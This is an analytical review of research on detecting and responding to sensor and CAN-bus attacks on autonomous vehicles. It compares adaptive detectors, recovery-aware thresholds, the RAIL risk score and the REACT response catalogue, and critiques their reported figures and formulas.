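The drift controls the detection delay, most strongly for replayed readings. The detector missed no attacks when the drift was between 0.2 and 0.8, but it began to miss some above 0.8.

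The paper's text and table give different detection times for the gradual attack. According to the text, a drift of 0.25 or less catches it within 1 second, and a drift of 0.8 takes 1.8 seconds. In the table, even a drift of 0.2 takes 1.57 seconds, 0.8 takes 2.56, and no listed setting detects the attack within 1 second. The two sets of figures may come from different thresholds, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

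The lookup table is also hard to use because the attack is not known in advance, so the car's settings must allow for the one that is slowest to detect. At a drift of 0.6, the slowest detection takes 2.72 seconds, which is manageable with a 3-second deadline. At a drift of 0.2, it still takes 2.21 seconds, so none of the listed settings is safe with a 2-second deadline. Smaller false offsets would take even longer to detect.

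Akowuah and Kong also compared their design with a detector that uses a fixed time window and can raise an alarm only when the window ends. When the deadline was 5 seconds after an attack began, the adaptive detector met it for all six attacks, while the fixed-window detector was late every time. This is weak evidence for adapting, because a CUSUM detector that never changed its drift would also have met the deadline. Even at a drift of 0.8, the least sensitive setting in the table, every attack took less than 5 seconds to detect.

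The value of adapting depends on how many false alarms the larger drift prevents. The paper reports that false alarms were very frequent at a drift of zero and fell steeply above it. If they are already rare at 0.2, the car could keep the drift fixed there, but 2.5 hours of driving is hardly enough to show whether they are. The experiments also used example deadlines and did not measure how accurate estimated deadlines would be.

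### Time windows that shrink near danger

*Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) replaced the recorded rates of change with a model of the vehicle. The model predicts the next state from the present state, the command and a disturbance of limited size. The method uses *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state a system could get into within a given time. For each future step, it draws a box around all the states that any permitted command could produce. The deadline is the last step before the box touches the unsafe region. The box is somewhat larger than necessary, so the deadline errs on the early side as long as the model and the disturbance limit are right.

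Suppose a car follows another at the same speed, 30 metres behind, and false readings could at worst make it accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. If the car ahead holds its speed, the follower would close the gap in √(2 × 30 / 3), or about 4.5 seconds. From 7.5 metres behind, it would take about 2.2 seconds.

The detector averages the residuals over a time window as long as the deadline, up to a fixed maximum. The window shrinks near danger, so averaging no longer hides a sudden jump. But some readings then fall outside the new window before the detector has finished checking them, so it first goes back and runs the shorter window over them.

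Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive detector on five simulated systems, including a turning vehicle and a quadrotor, with three kinds of attack and 100 runs of each combination. Their results add up to 96 missed deadlines in 1,500 runs, compared with 1,132 for a fixed window. However, the adaptive detector's false-alarm rate exceeded the set limit in 478 runs, and the fixed window's did so in 224. When the attack biased the turning vehicle's readings, the adaptive detector missed no deadlines and the fixed one missed 34, but the adaptive detector had too many false alarms in 71 runs and the fixed one in only 5. When the attack delayed the vehicle's readings, even the adaptive detector was late in 76 of 100 runs. The researchers attribute missed deadlines to attacks with a negligible effect, but their example is a motor with only three misses.

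The team also drove a radio-controlled car at 4 metres per second and added 2.5 metres per second to its speed reading. A cruise control slows the car when the reading rises, and the team had defined speeds below 2 metres per second as unsafe. The adaptive detector, which had shrunk its window, raised the alarm at the first false reading because the jump exceeded its threshold of about 1.4 metres per second. A detector with a fixed window of 30 readings, or 1.5 seconds, raised the alarm only after the car had slowed to below 2 metres per second.

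These tests understate a problem with steering on real roads, where a car is always close to the edge of its lane. A car that has 0.9 metres between its side and the lane line and can accelerate sideways at 2 metres per second squared can cross the line in just under a second, whether the motorway is empty or full. A detector that adjusted its sensitivity to this deadline would stay at or near its most sensitive setting for the whole journey and raise more false alarms as a result. Adjustment is more useful for speed and following distance, where the deadline varies widely with the traffic.

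A vehicle model is not always available. In *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS* (2023), Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong returned to the driving recordings used in 2021. They forecast each sensor's readings statistically and set the deadline at the time when the forecast first enters the unsafe range. This takes little computing, whereas one method of reachability analysis from data needed 39 minutes for a single calculation. But the forecast predicts likely readings, not the worst that an attacker could cause, so the deadline can be too late. Akowuah and colleagues accept that their detector may sometimes act on a wrong deadline.

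### Leaving enough time to recover

The deadline for an alarm must fall before the moment of collision to leave time for braking. In the 30-metre example, the follower would be closing at more than 13 metres per second when it hit the car ahead. Suppose it can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the alarm comes after *T* seconds, the car has already closed 1.5*T*² metres of the gap, and it closes another 0.75*T*² metres while braking back to the speed of the car ahead. These distances add up to 30 metres when *T* is about 3.7 seconds, so the alarm must come by then, about 0.8 seconds before the collision would occur at 4.5 seconds.

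Braking is the simplest form of recovery. Other designs switch to a separate recovery controller, which steers the vehicle back to a safe target region while the attack continues. *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) and *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describe controllers of this kind. Recovery designs usually rely on an existing detector, so they cannot help if its alarm comes too late.

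*Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, describes a later design that sets the detector's sensitivity according to whether the vehicle can still recover. The software first works out the range of states the vehicle might be in. For each of the next three control steps, it then checks whether some series of commands would bring the vehicle back to the target region without entering the unsafe one. If one exists for all three steps, the software raises the alarm threshold as far as it can while keeping recovery possible at all three. If not, it lowers the threshold.

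The team simulated a line of four vehicles, a car keeping its lane, and an aircraft controlling its pitch, each under three kinds of attack, with 100 runs per combination. The new detector kept the three-step margin until its alarm in every run. In the lane-keeping runs, a CUSUM detector lost the margin in 54 to 63 runs out of 100, depending on the attack, and a fixed-window detector in 72 to 80. The new detector also had the lowest false-alarm rate in seven of the nine combinations. In lane keeping, its rate was about 7 to 8%, against 9 to 17% for the others. If these percentages are per control step, at 25 steps a second, the new detector would still raise nearly two false alarms a second.

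A test with a small four-wheeled car shows why the margin matters. The car followed a circular track at 0.3 metres per second while the team falsified its inertial sensor. The fixed-window detector raised the alarm while the car was still on the track, but the car hit an obstacle during recovery. The new detector raised the alarm earlier, and the car returned to its path.

For following another car, *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) offers a simpler guarantee. The car keeps a gap of at least:

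*hv* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is its speed, *a* is its full braking deceleration and *h* is the time headway, the number of seconds allowed for a reaction. At 25 metres per second, with a headway of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the two parts are 37.5 and 52 metres. The headway serves as the deadline for the alarm. If the alarm comes within 1.5 seconds, the car has used up at most the first 37.5 metres and still has the 52 metres it needs to stop under full braking, even if the car ahead stops instantly.

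A 1.5-second headway would be hard for the 2021 detector to meet. At its fastest listed setting, it caught four of its six attacks within that time, but not the gradual shift or the delayed readings. The proof also assumes that the car never exceeds its starting speed during the undetected attack. A speed sensor that reads too low, Akowuah and Kong's opening example, would break that assumption by making the car accelerate.

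### When the deadline depends on a false reading

Every estimated deadline depends on the vehicle's position, speed or distance to an obstacle, and the attack may have falsified any of these. If a car is 7.5 metres behind another but a spoofed LiDAR puts the gap at 30 metres, the estimated time to a collision is 4.5 seconds instead of 2.2. The false reading misleads the driving software and makes the detector less sensitive when it should be more sensitive. An attacker could also fake an obstacle, making the detector so sensitive that ordinary errors set it off.

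The 2021 method is directly exposed to false sensor readings because it calculates the deadline from the latest readings. Using the shortest deadline gives some protection if several sensors measure the same danger. If radar correctly puts the gap at 7.5 metres, giving a deadline of 2.2 seconds, a false LiDAR reading could shorten the deadline but not lengthen it.

Zhang and colleagues start instead from the most recent state that has passed out of the detection window without an alarm. *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used stored data to estimate a system's present state when some of its components were compromised. Older data are safer only if the detector would already have caught an attack on them. A false offset too small to raise an alarm passes out of the window and becomes part of the trusted record. The window also shrinks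 near danger, which adds to the problem because a reading then counts as trustworthy after only a step or two. *Sensor Attack Detection and Recovery in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, Sokolsky and Kong, 2025) still lists finding an attack's start time among the main challenges, and without that time the car cannot determine which stored readings are clean.

Xu and colleagues criticise this reliance on past readings and instead calculate a range for the true state. If the detector has not raised an alarm, the recent residuals must add up to less than the threshold, which limits how far the true state can be from the predicted one. This limit loosens with every step, so a slower calculation runs in parallel and periodically tightens it by searching recent data for the explanation that requires the fewest attacked sensors. In the simulations, this search took 12 to 24 milliseconds on a desktop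 processor, while the remaining calculations took less than 5 milliseconds of each 40-millisecond step.

The search assumes that attackers prefer to falsify few sensors. If an attacker controlled most of them and kept their readings consistent, the simplest explanation would be that the uncompromised ones were under attack. The range could then exclude the vehicle's true state, and recovery would no longer be guaranteed. The method also assumes a linear model and known limits on noise, and these assumptions are easier to satisfy for a slow test car than for a car on an icy road.

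Two recent designs for handling suspect sensors could each support a deadline estimate. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) estimates which sensors are under attack, updates that estimate with each alarm and disables the compromised ones. A car could then base its deadline on the sensors that remain. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, avoid working out the full state, which can require checking a very large number of sensor combinations. They calculate safe commands directly from past commands and readings, with cautious limits to allow for false readings.

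This caution can lead to more false alarms. When the range of possible states is wider, one of them reaches the unsafe region sooner, so the detector has to be more sensitive. In the simulated line of vehicles, Xu and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate rose from zero to 53% when they quadrupled the noise and halved the size of the target region. Heavy rain could similarly raise the false-alarm rate in a road car.

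## The case for one risk score that changes how the car drives

An adaptive detector still produces a yes-or-no alarm, and the car drives normally until then. Another group of researchers wants the car to combine several warning signals into a single intrusion risk score and to drive more cautiously as the score rises.

Part of the case for a single risk score is that signals too weak to justify an alarm alone could justify one together. A gust of wind can push a car off its planned curve, spray can disturb its LiDAR readings, and ordinary traffic can bring an object close. If each of these happened in one second out of a hundred, independently of the others, all three would coincide only once in a million seconds, or about 278 hours of driving. But these events aren't always independent. In a storm, gusts, spray and sudden braking often come together, so their coincidence is weak evidence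 of an attack.

An emergency stop is dangerous if the alarm is false, so the car needs strong evidence before making one. It can slow down slightly on much weaker evidence.

### What a sudden response costs

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) reports simulations of a car whose automatic emergency braking relied on its LiDAR. On a highway, a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. In nearly three-quarters of those cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the headway fell below 1.2 seconds right after the braking, which raised the risk of a rear-end collision.

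Waiting for confirmation is also risky. When the car ahead vanished from the LiDAR data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the reappearing car as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

Ganiuly and colleagues therefore tried a compromise that did not require the controller to detect whether the car was under attack. Their modified controller waited for an obstacle to persist briefly before emergency braking, limited abrupt changes in braking, and slowed the car when detections became unstable. They report that this reduced both collision risk and false emergency braking.

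A yes-or-no trigger need not lead to a harsh response. *TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a cruise control system that switches immediately to a separate driving policy when its readings become implausible. A model of normal car-following calculates how strongly the car's acceleration should respond to the gap to the car ahead, the difference in speed between the two cars, and its own speed. The limits for each of these three sensitivities come from attack-free driving, and a single value outside its limits triggers the switch. For example, if the speeds stay the same, halving the gap makes the sensitivity to the gap eight times larger.

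The new policy uses the corrupted readings to estimate the true gap and speeds, and keeps following the car ahead. In tests with six kinds of attack, Yang and colleagues found it more accurate and safer than earlier recovery methods. The drawback is that the car takes no precautions while its readings are unusual but still within the limits.

### How RAIL combines three cues

In *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) present RAIL, a design that does take precautions at this stage. They acknowledge recent response systems such as REACT, but argue that most earlier work separates detection from control or offers only a few fixed responses.

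RAIL sits between the car's controls and a driving policy, which is software that has learned by trial and error how to steer and accelerate. Ten times a second, it calculates three cues, each between 0 and 1:

- The *curvature cue* compares the curve the car planned with the curve it is driving, which RAIL calculates by dividing the rate of turn by the speed. A large difference may mean that someone is interfering with the steering.
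- The *time-to-collision cue* rises as the car gets closer to hitting something. Its formula is exp(−*t*/*τ*), where *t* is the time to collision and *τ* sets the scale. If *τ* is 3 seconds, the cue is 0.14 at 6 seconds from a collision and 0.72 at 1 second.
- The *LiDAR cue* compares 72 distance readings around the car with the pattern in clean data. A departure counts for more if the reading normally varies little.

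RAIL multiplies each cue by a weight and combines the results into the intrusion risk score:

score = 1 − product of (1 − weight × cue)

The formula, called a noisy-OR, treats each weighted cue as an independent probability of danger and calculates the probability that at least one of the dangers is real. The weights are 0.3 for curvature, 0.4 for time to collision and 0.3 for LiDAR. RAIL intervenes when the score exceeds 0.3.

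| Curvature cue | Time-to-collision cue | LiDAR cue | Score | Does RAIL intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.706 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.422 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | No |

The second row supports the claim about weak signals, since none of these half-strength cues alone would raise the score above 0.2. But the last two rows contradict the paper's argument that a single strong anomaly is enough. With these weights, that is true only of time to collision. If an attacker turned the steering as far from the plan as possible on an empty road, the score would reach 0.3 but not exceed it, and RAIL would not intervene until another cue also rose.

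With the same weights, a simple weighted sum of the signals can never be lower than the noisy-OR score. It would be 1 in the first row and 0.5 in the second. This contradicts another argument by Wasif and colleagues, that adding up signals underestimates risk and their formula avoids this.

The printed formulas also put two cues well above zero when nothing is wrong. The curvature and LiDAR cues both use a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when its input is zero. The curvature cue would be 0.5 when the car followed its plan perfectly, and the LiDAR cue would be about 0.5 for a typical clean scan. This conflicts with the table, which is based on cues that are zero when nothing is wrong, and with the paper's description of the curvature cue as near zero for small errors. With the printed formulas, the score on an empty road would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.28. The average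 reported in the experiments was 0.15, so the software probably used a different scaling.

The resting score matters to anyone who wants to rebuild RAIL. If *τ* were 3 seconds, then with a resting score of 0.28, an object 7.7 seconds away would trigger an intervention, whereas with a resting score of zero, the object would have to be less than 0.9 seconds away.

The cues are not independent either. In RAIL's tests, the time-to-collision and LiDAR-pattern cues both depend on LiDAR data, so one spoofed object can raise both. The time-to-collision cue also measures danger rather than evidence of an attack, so it rises just as much for a real child in the road as for a phantom. RAIL is also meant to detect attacks on the car's network, but none of its cues uses network traffic.

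### From a score to a change in driving

Below the threshold, the car carries out the policy's action *a* unchanged. Above it, RAIL calculates a protective action *ã* and blends the two:

*u* = (1 − *α*) *a* + *α* *ã*

The authority *α* runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the score. Suppose the policy wants to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, while the protective action is to brake at 3. The car holds its speed when *α* is 0.25 and brakes at 2 metres per second squared when *α* is 0.75. RAIL smooths the score over time and limits how quickly the commands can change, so one odd reading does not jolt the car, but this also delays the response to a real attack. The paper does not give the formula that converts the score to *α*, so it is unclear how gently the intervention begins.

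RAIL has several protections, including a steering limit, extra braking and a speed cap. It chooses among them with a contextual bandit, a simple learning method that favours options that worked in similar situations. Each protection has a score based on the three cues, and a higher score makes RAIL more likely to choose it. If the steering limit scored 2.4 and extra braking 0.7, RAIL would choose the steering limit about 85% of the time. This randomness lets RAIL keep learning and decreases during training.

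A choice counts as a success if no human takes over within a set time, with a small penalty for changing the policy's action too much. When a false alarm raises the risk score, the protection still gets credit for avoiding a takeover that no one would have needed to make anyway. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, a remote operator would have to make the takeovers, or every choice would count as a success.

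A human can override RAIL at any time. The training software replays takeovers and high-risk moments more often than ordinary driving, so the policy learns most from situations that went wrong or nearly did.

Blending can fail because, as *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out, the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. For example, a car can pass a parked lorry on either side, but the average of the two paths leads straight into it. RAIL is less prone to this problem because its protections modify the policy's own action instead of proposing a separate route. However, a steering limit could still cause a collision by halving a swerve that would have avoided it.

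*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes a related problem with human input. If a driver looks up from a phone, wrongly expects a crash and jerks the wheel, blending that command into the car's steering can make a safe path unsafe. A guard that ignores unsafe human input prevents this. But when the car has to merge into heavy traffic and its software finds no safe route, the same guard blocks the driver's input and the car stays where it is. RAIL lets the human overrule it, so the car doesn't get stuck this way, but a driver's mistaken command can still make a safe path unsafe.

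### RAIL under attack

Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads and traffic. In one attack, false steering or acceleration commands of up to half the full range lasted 5 seconds and recurred every 30 seconds. In the other, a phantom object appeared 4 metres ahead on the same schedule. They counted an attack as successful if the car crashed or left the road.

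The comparison included PPO, a standard method for learning by trial and error, and HACO and HAIM, two earlier methods that learn from human interventions.

| Method | Injected commands: attack success | Injected commands: human takeover | LiDAR spoofing: attack success | LiDAR spoofing: human takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 62% | 85% | 23% | 21% |
| HACO | 75% | 90% | 29% | 24% |
| HAIM | 65% | 74% | 20% | 17% |
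| RAIL | 34% | 37% | 11% | 3% |

Attacks succeeded roughly half as often against RAIL as against HAIM, the stronger of the earlier human-in-the-loop methods, and RAIL needed far fewer takeovers. A third of the command attacks still succeeded against RAIL, even with a human available to take over.

The result for injected commands also depends on where the attack enters. The simulation added the false commands after the driving policy but before RAIL's safety layer, so the layer could correct them. This is a fair model of a compromised driving program, but not of an attacker who writes directly to the CAN bus, because those messages can bypass the safety layer and reach the steering or brakes. RAIL might detect the resulting change in the car's path, but its blended command would compete with the forged one.

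The LiDAR result doesn't account for needless braking, the most likely harm from a phantom object. A car that stopped in traffic for no reason would count as having resisted the attack, provided nothing hit it. The learned choice of protection could help avoid needless braking, because a close object with a normal LiDAR pattern is more likely to be real than one with an unusual pattern. But a real object in an unusual place could produce the same cues as a phantom.

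Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. By the paper's definitions, a run that reaches its goal cannot include a crash or a departure from the road. Yet under injected commands, HAIM reached its goal in 62% of runs while the attack succeeded in 65%. These rates add up to more than 100%, so they must come from different sets of runs or different counting rules. The paper gives no margins of error for the attack results, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

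More importantly, none of the methods RAIL was compared with was an attack detector. The experiment shows that a policy with RAIL's protections resists attacks better than policies without them. Testing whether a combined score is better than separate alarms would require giving the same protections to a set of single-signal detectors, such as a motion monitor and a LiDAR check.

### RAIL without an attack

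In ordinary MetaDrive driving, RAIL and HAIM both reached the goal in 85% of runs, with 0.75 and 0.76 safety violations per run. A human expert reached it every time, with 0.03 violations per run. RAIL and HAIM had each learned from only 30,000 steps, about 50 minutes of simulated driving at ten steps a second.

RAIL's results in a second simulator, CARLA, were mixed. It reached the goal in 41% of runs, compared with 38% for HAIM and 35% for HACO. But it averaged 12.38 safety violations (collisions or lane departures) per run, more than HAIM's 11.25 and HACO's 12.14, though far fewer than PPO's 80.84. RAIL failed most runs even without an attack, so it is still far from use on a road.

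Wasif and colleagues also removed or changed parts of RAIL one at a time in MetaDrive.

| Version | Runs reaching the goal | Safety violations per run | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 85% | 0.75 | 22.8 |
| Without curvature cue | 78% | 0.80 | 22.7 |
| Without time-to-collision cue | 67% | 1.02 | 22.5 |
| Without LiDAR cue | 83% | 0.77 | 23.3 |
| Fixed protections instead of a learned choice | 79% | 1.10 | 19.7 |
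| Equal weights | 81% | 0.79 | 20.4 |
| No penalty for overusing protection | 74% | 0.72 | 16.6 |

The full version's figures match those from driving without an attack, so these tests probably did not include attacks. They show which parts help in ordinary traffic, where time to collision matters most. The LiDAR cue made little difference, but its main purpose is to detect spoofing, which these tests probably did not include.

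The last row shows how a graded response can make a car too cautious to be useful as transport. Without a penalty for overuse, the car slowed from 22.8 to 16.6 kilometres per hour and reached its goal less often, although it had slightly fewer violations. Many of the failed runs may have ended at the simulator's time limit.

The equal-weights row is more surprising, because the weights change only slightly, from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to a third each. This raises the highest score that curvature or LiDAR can produce alone from 0.3 to 0.33, which is above the threshold. Either cue could then trigger an intervention by itself, which may explain the lower speed. If so, RAIL's behaviour depends on a very narrow margin between its weights and its threshold.

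### Which signals other designs join

Several other designs are also meant to combine signals and adapt the response. *A Risk-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for AI-Driven Intrusion Detection* (Shafiq, Irshad and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that starts from the CAN bus and learns which countermeasure to take. *Self-Aware Cybersecurity Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Adu-Kyere, Nigussie and Isoaho, 2023), from the University of Turku, proposes layers of software that monitor, analyse and respond. Grimm's doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring* (2026), uses the risk analysis from a car's development to decide what to monitor. The 2026 resilience design by Tsai and colleagues pairs a behaviour model with a check on software files.

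| Design | Signals joined | What determines the response | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafiq and colleagues | CAN traffic, importance of the control unit, speed, safety state | Risk score and learned choice | Recorded CAN traffic with simulated speed and safety state |
| Adu-Kyere and colleagues | Processes, services and network traffic, in principle | Severity threshold | Nothing |
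| Grimm | Network and computer logs, driving situation, design documents | Human analyst | One attack on a miniature truck |
| Tsai and colleagues | None; two detectors work separately | Changed software file | Small research car |

Shafiq and colleagues come closest to RAIL's idea of a single score, but they add the signals:

risk = *αP* + *βC* + *γV* + *δS*

*P* is a neural network's estimate of the probability of an attack, based on 50 CAN messages at a time. *C* is the importance of the affected control unit, *V* is the car's speed and *S* describes the car's safety state. The four weights add up to 1. Combining these factors is sound because a false message to the brakes at motorway speed matters more than one to the radio in a car park.

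Adding the terms, however, lets the context raise the score when there is no sign of an attack. If all four weights are 0.25, normal brake messages at top speed would score 0.5, even with an attack probability of zero. An attack with a probability of one on an unimportant unit in a parked car would score only 0.25. Multiplying the probability of an attack by its likely consequences would avoid this, since a probability of zero would give a risk of zero.

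A second neural network then chooses among monitoring, slowing the flow of messages, isolating a control unit, entering a safe mode and making an emergency stop. In tests on a public set of recorded attacks, the detector classified all 4,200 test sequences correctly. The learned responses reduced the average "damage cost" by about 55%, from 0.3927 to 0.1781.

Shafiq and colleagues compared their system with one that monitored the attack and did nothing. Almost any sensible response would beat that, and with perfect detection, a one-line rule that entered safe mode during every attack might have done as well. The cost also came from the team's own model, since the recordings could not show how a real car would have reacted. The team acknowledges that it simulated the vehicle's state and used only one dataset. The design combines network signals with driving context but does not check whether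 the car's motion agrees with the messages.

The Turku architecture is broader but much less specific. Software agents collect information from programs, services and network connections, and label each incident by trust and severity. Below a severity threshold, a fail-over mechanism compensates for the problem, for instance by switching to a duplicate component. At or above it, a fallback mechanism takes over and may hand control to a person or an operations centre. A tamper-proof black box records each decision, and the car calls for remote help if neither mechanism resolves the incident.

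This is a graded response with two steps, but Adu-Kyere and colleagues do not explain how to calculate severity from the different signals or where to set the threshold. They present three algorithms but no experiment, so the architecture is better evidence of what such a system would need than of whether it would work.

### Choosing signals before the car is built

Grimm's thesis uses risk scores earlier, during development, to decide which steps of an attack the car must be able to observe. Engineers already list the paths an attacker could take to cause harm, break each path into steps and rate its risk from 1 to 5. Under Grimm's rule, a path with a risk of 2 needs monitoring only at the threat itself, such as a forged message. At 3, the attacker's entry point needs monitoring too, and at 5 every step does. An optimisation then selects the smallest set of sensors that covers all the required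 steps.

RAIL's three cues (curvature, time to collision and LiDAR patterns) seem arbitrary by comparison. Nothing in its design shows that they cover the most important attacks. A forged software update, for example, might affect none of them until the car began to drive badly. Grimm's method would reveal such a gap before the car was built, if the engineers had thought of the attack.

When a car on the road sends an alert, a database links it to the car's software, known risks and situation. In the demonstration, an attacker gained access to a miniature truck through a manipulated software component and crashed the program that controls its adaptive headlights. The database connected the alerts to an attack path with the highest risk rating and showed that the truck was moving in the dark. This context would be useful for any risk score, because a headlight failure matters far more at night.

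However, an analyst drew these conclusions, and the thesis does not combine the signals into a single score while the car drives. Grimm had also written a detection rule with this attack in mind, so the demonstration shows how the database helps interpret an alert but does not test how reliably the system would detect an unfamiliar attack.

### When one signal is enough

Tsai and colleagues chose not to trigger an emergency stop, because the car can keep driving on its backup perception software. In one test, the car detected altered files after 0.030 seconds and restored the trusted versions 0.002 seconds later. In another, the car was travelling at about 0.33 metres per second and still stopped correctly at a stop sign 10 seconds after the attack.

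The 0.030 seconds may be unusually fast. The team tested checks every 1, 3 and 5 seconds, so after a change made at a random moment, the next check would come half an interval later on average, or at least 0.5 seconds. The checks found every alteration, regardless of the interval or the car's speed.

The other detector, which uses the vehicle model from GPS-IDS, looks for the effects of a laser blinding the depth camera. Its best classifier found 89% of attack samples in cross-validation, and 80% of its alarms were correct. On one portion of the data, it missed no attacks and wrongly flagged 3.98% of normal samples, but its threshold was tuned on that same data, so the cross-validation figures are a safer guide. Altered files, not a blinded camera, triggered the reported switch to a backup.

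Combining these two detectors would help only the camera alarm, which is uncertain and could benefit from supporting evidence. A gradual slowdown would also suit it well. A changed file fingerprint is almost certain proof that the software differs from the approved version, but in a score like RAIL's, a weight of 0.3 would stop it from triggering a response alone. A combined score therefore needs a way for decisive signals to bypass it.

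## Whether the car, an operations centre or a person should choose the response

Designs differ on whether the car, a remote security team or a person who can take over the driving should choose the response once a detector has raised an alarm. In RAIL, software in the car chooses the response to a suspected attack, and a person can overrule it. Grimm's design sends alerts to a human analyst instead.

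Those who want the car to decide argue that waiting for someone else to do so takes too long. In *REACT*, Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024) consider a near-real-time response unrealistic if the car must send large amounts of data to a remote team and wait for a human decision. They cite a warning from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that responding to a serious attack could take days or even weeks. Meanwhile the car would have to run with a compromised component or without it. They also doubt that a remote team could keep up with a large fleet, since each car can accumulate terabytes of data, and note that attackers may target the radio link.

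ENISA's figure of days or weeks is plausible for investigating a flaw and issuing a software update. Ordering one car to stop could be much faster, so the figure is a weaker argument against remote decisions than it first appears.

The case for letting the remote team, called a vehicle security operations centre, choose the response is that it has more information than a single car and works for the company that must answer to regulators. A car that receives a strange message can't tell whether one of its control units is faulty or someone is attacking every car of the same model. A team that receives alarms from the whole fleet often can, and it also knows which software versions have known flaws.

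A person who takes over the driving can use judgement that software lacks, for instance to see that an "obstacle" is a plastic bag. If that person is in the car, the handover needs no radio link, but it takes time. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 280 metres in that time. Taking the wheel also achieves little if an attacker controls the steering unit.

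### The responses REACT can choose from

REACT, by Hamad and colleagues, is the most detailed design for letting the car choose the response. It bases the choice on what an attack does to the car rather than how the attack works, because a new attack may not match any known pattern. They distinguish five outcomes and list responses for each.

| Outcome of the attack | Example | Some of the listed responses |
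|---|---|---|
| False or altered information | Wrong speed reading on the bus | Use redundant information, re-initialise the device |
| False or altered timing | Delayed control messages | Correct the timing, redirect traffic |
| Disclosure of information | Intruder reads stored location data | Tighten access control, isolate the network |
| Unavailable system | Flood of messages blocks a sensor's data | Limit the attacker's resources, enter safe mode |
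| False or altered behaviour | Car accelerates because of a tampered image | Correct the behaviour, restart the system, enter safe mode |

The catalogue contains 33 responses, 14 of which suit any outcome, including isolating a component, killing a process, notifying the operations centre and doing nothing. Nearly all 33 act on computers and messages. Safe mode comes closest to a driving manoeuvre, but Hamad and colleagues leave its details to earlier work, so REACT does not specify where or how a car should stop.

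To compare responses, REACT first scores the attack's impact:

impact = *w*<sub>S</sub>*S* + *w*<sub>F</sub>*F* + *w*<sub>O</sub>*O* + *w*<sub>P</sub>*P* + *w*<sub>E</sub>*E*

The five scores are for safety, finance, operation, privacy and environment, meaning the car's situation and surroundings. Each can be 0, 1, 10 or 100, and each has a weight *w*. The formula adapts HEAVENS, a method for rating risks during car design. In HEAVENS, the safety and financial scores can reach 1,000, but the operation and privacy scores can only reach 100. Hamad and colleagues use the same scale for all five. They argue that safety and operation usually matter more than money and privacy in a car. However, if all the weights are equal, a severe loss of privacy counts as much as a severe danger.

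The environment score could reflect road conditions or nearby objects. The prototype uses only speed:

| Speed | Environment score |
|---|---|
| Below 30 km/h | 0 |
| 30 to below 50 km/h | 1 |
| 50 to below 75 km/h | 10 |
| 75 km/h or more | 100 |

Each response has a cost, the weighted sum of its effects on availability and performance, and a benefit, scored for safety, finance, operation and privacy. Security experts set the initial values. REACT then applies one response at a time, and only if the response's cost is lower than the attack's impact.

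Hamad and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a response. The first picks the allowed response with the highest benefit, and the second picks the one with the lowest cost. The third ranks responses by a weighted score but does not enforce the cost rule, and in one test it proposed responses with a higher cost than the attack. The team rejected it for automatic use. Always picking the lowest-cost response also worked badly, because the method repeated a response even after it had failed. The team therefore recommends picking the first response for its high benefit and using the lowest-cost method for follow-up steps such as notifying the operations centre.

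### One choice worked by hand

In one of the team's two test cases, an intruder gains access to information in the infotainment system. The impact is 120 when the car is parked and 220 at 100 km/h, and the difference comes entirely from the speed score. The costs and benefits below are invented, with all weights set to one.

| Response | Availability cost | Performance cost | Total cost | Benefit |
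|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand extra authentication | 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Restart the infotainment gateway | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Isolate the gateway from the network | 100 | 100 | 200 | 210 |

When the car is parked, the rule excludes isolation because it would do more harm than the attack. That leaves a restart, which is chosen if the system picks the response with the most benefit, and extra authentication, which is chosen if it picks the one that does the least harm. At 100 km/h, the rule allows all three responses, and isolation has the most benefit.

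This is backwards for many components. Speed raises the attack's impact but not the cost of the response, even though suddenly losing a component is usually more dangerous at 100 km/h than in a car park. Adding speed to the cost formula would correct this.

The rule also excludes very little when an attack is serious. In the other test case, tampered camera images affect the car's acceleration, and the impact is 200 even at a standstill. With weights of one, no ordinary response can have a cost above 200. Once the car reaches 30 km/h, the impact is at least 201, so the rule excludes nothing.

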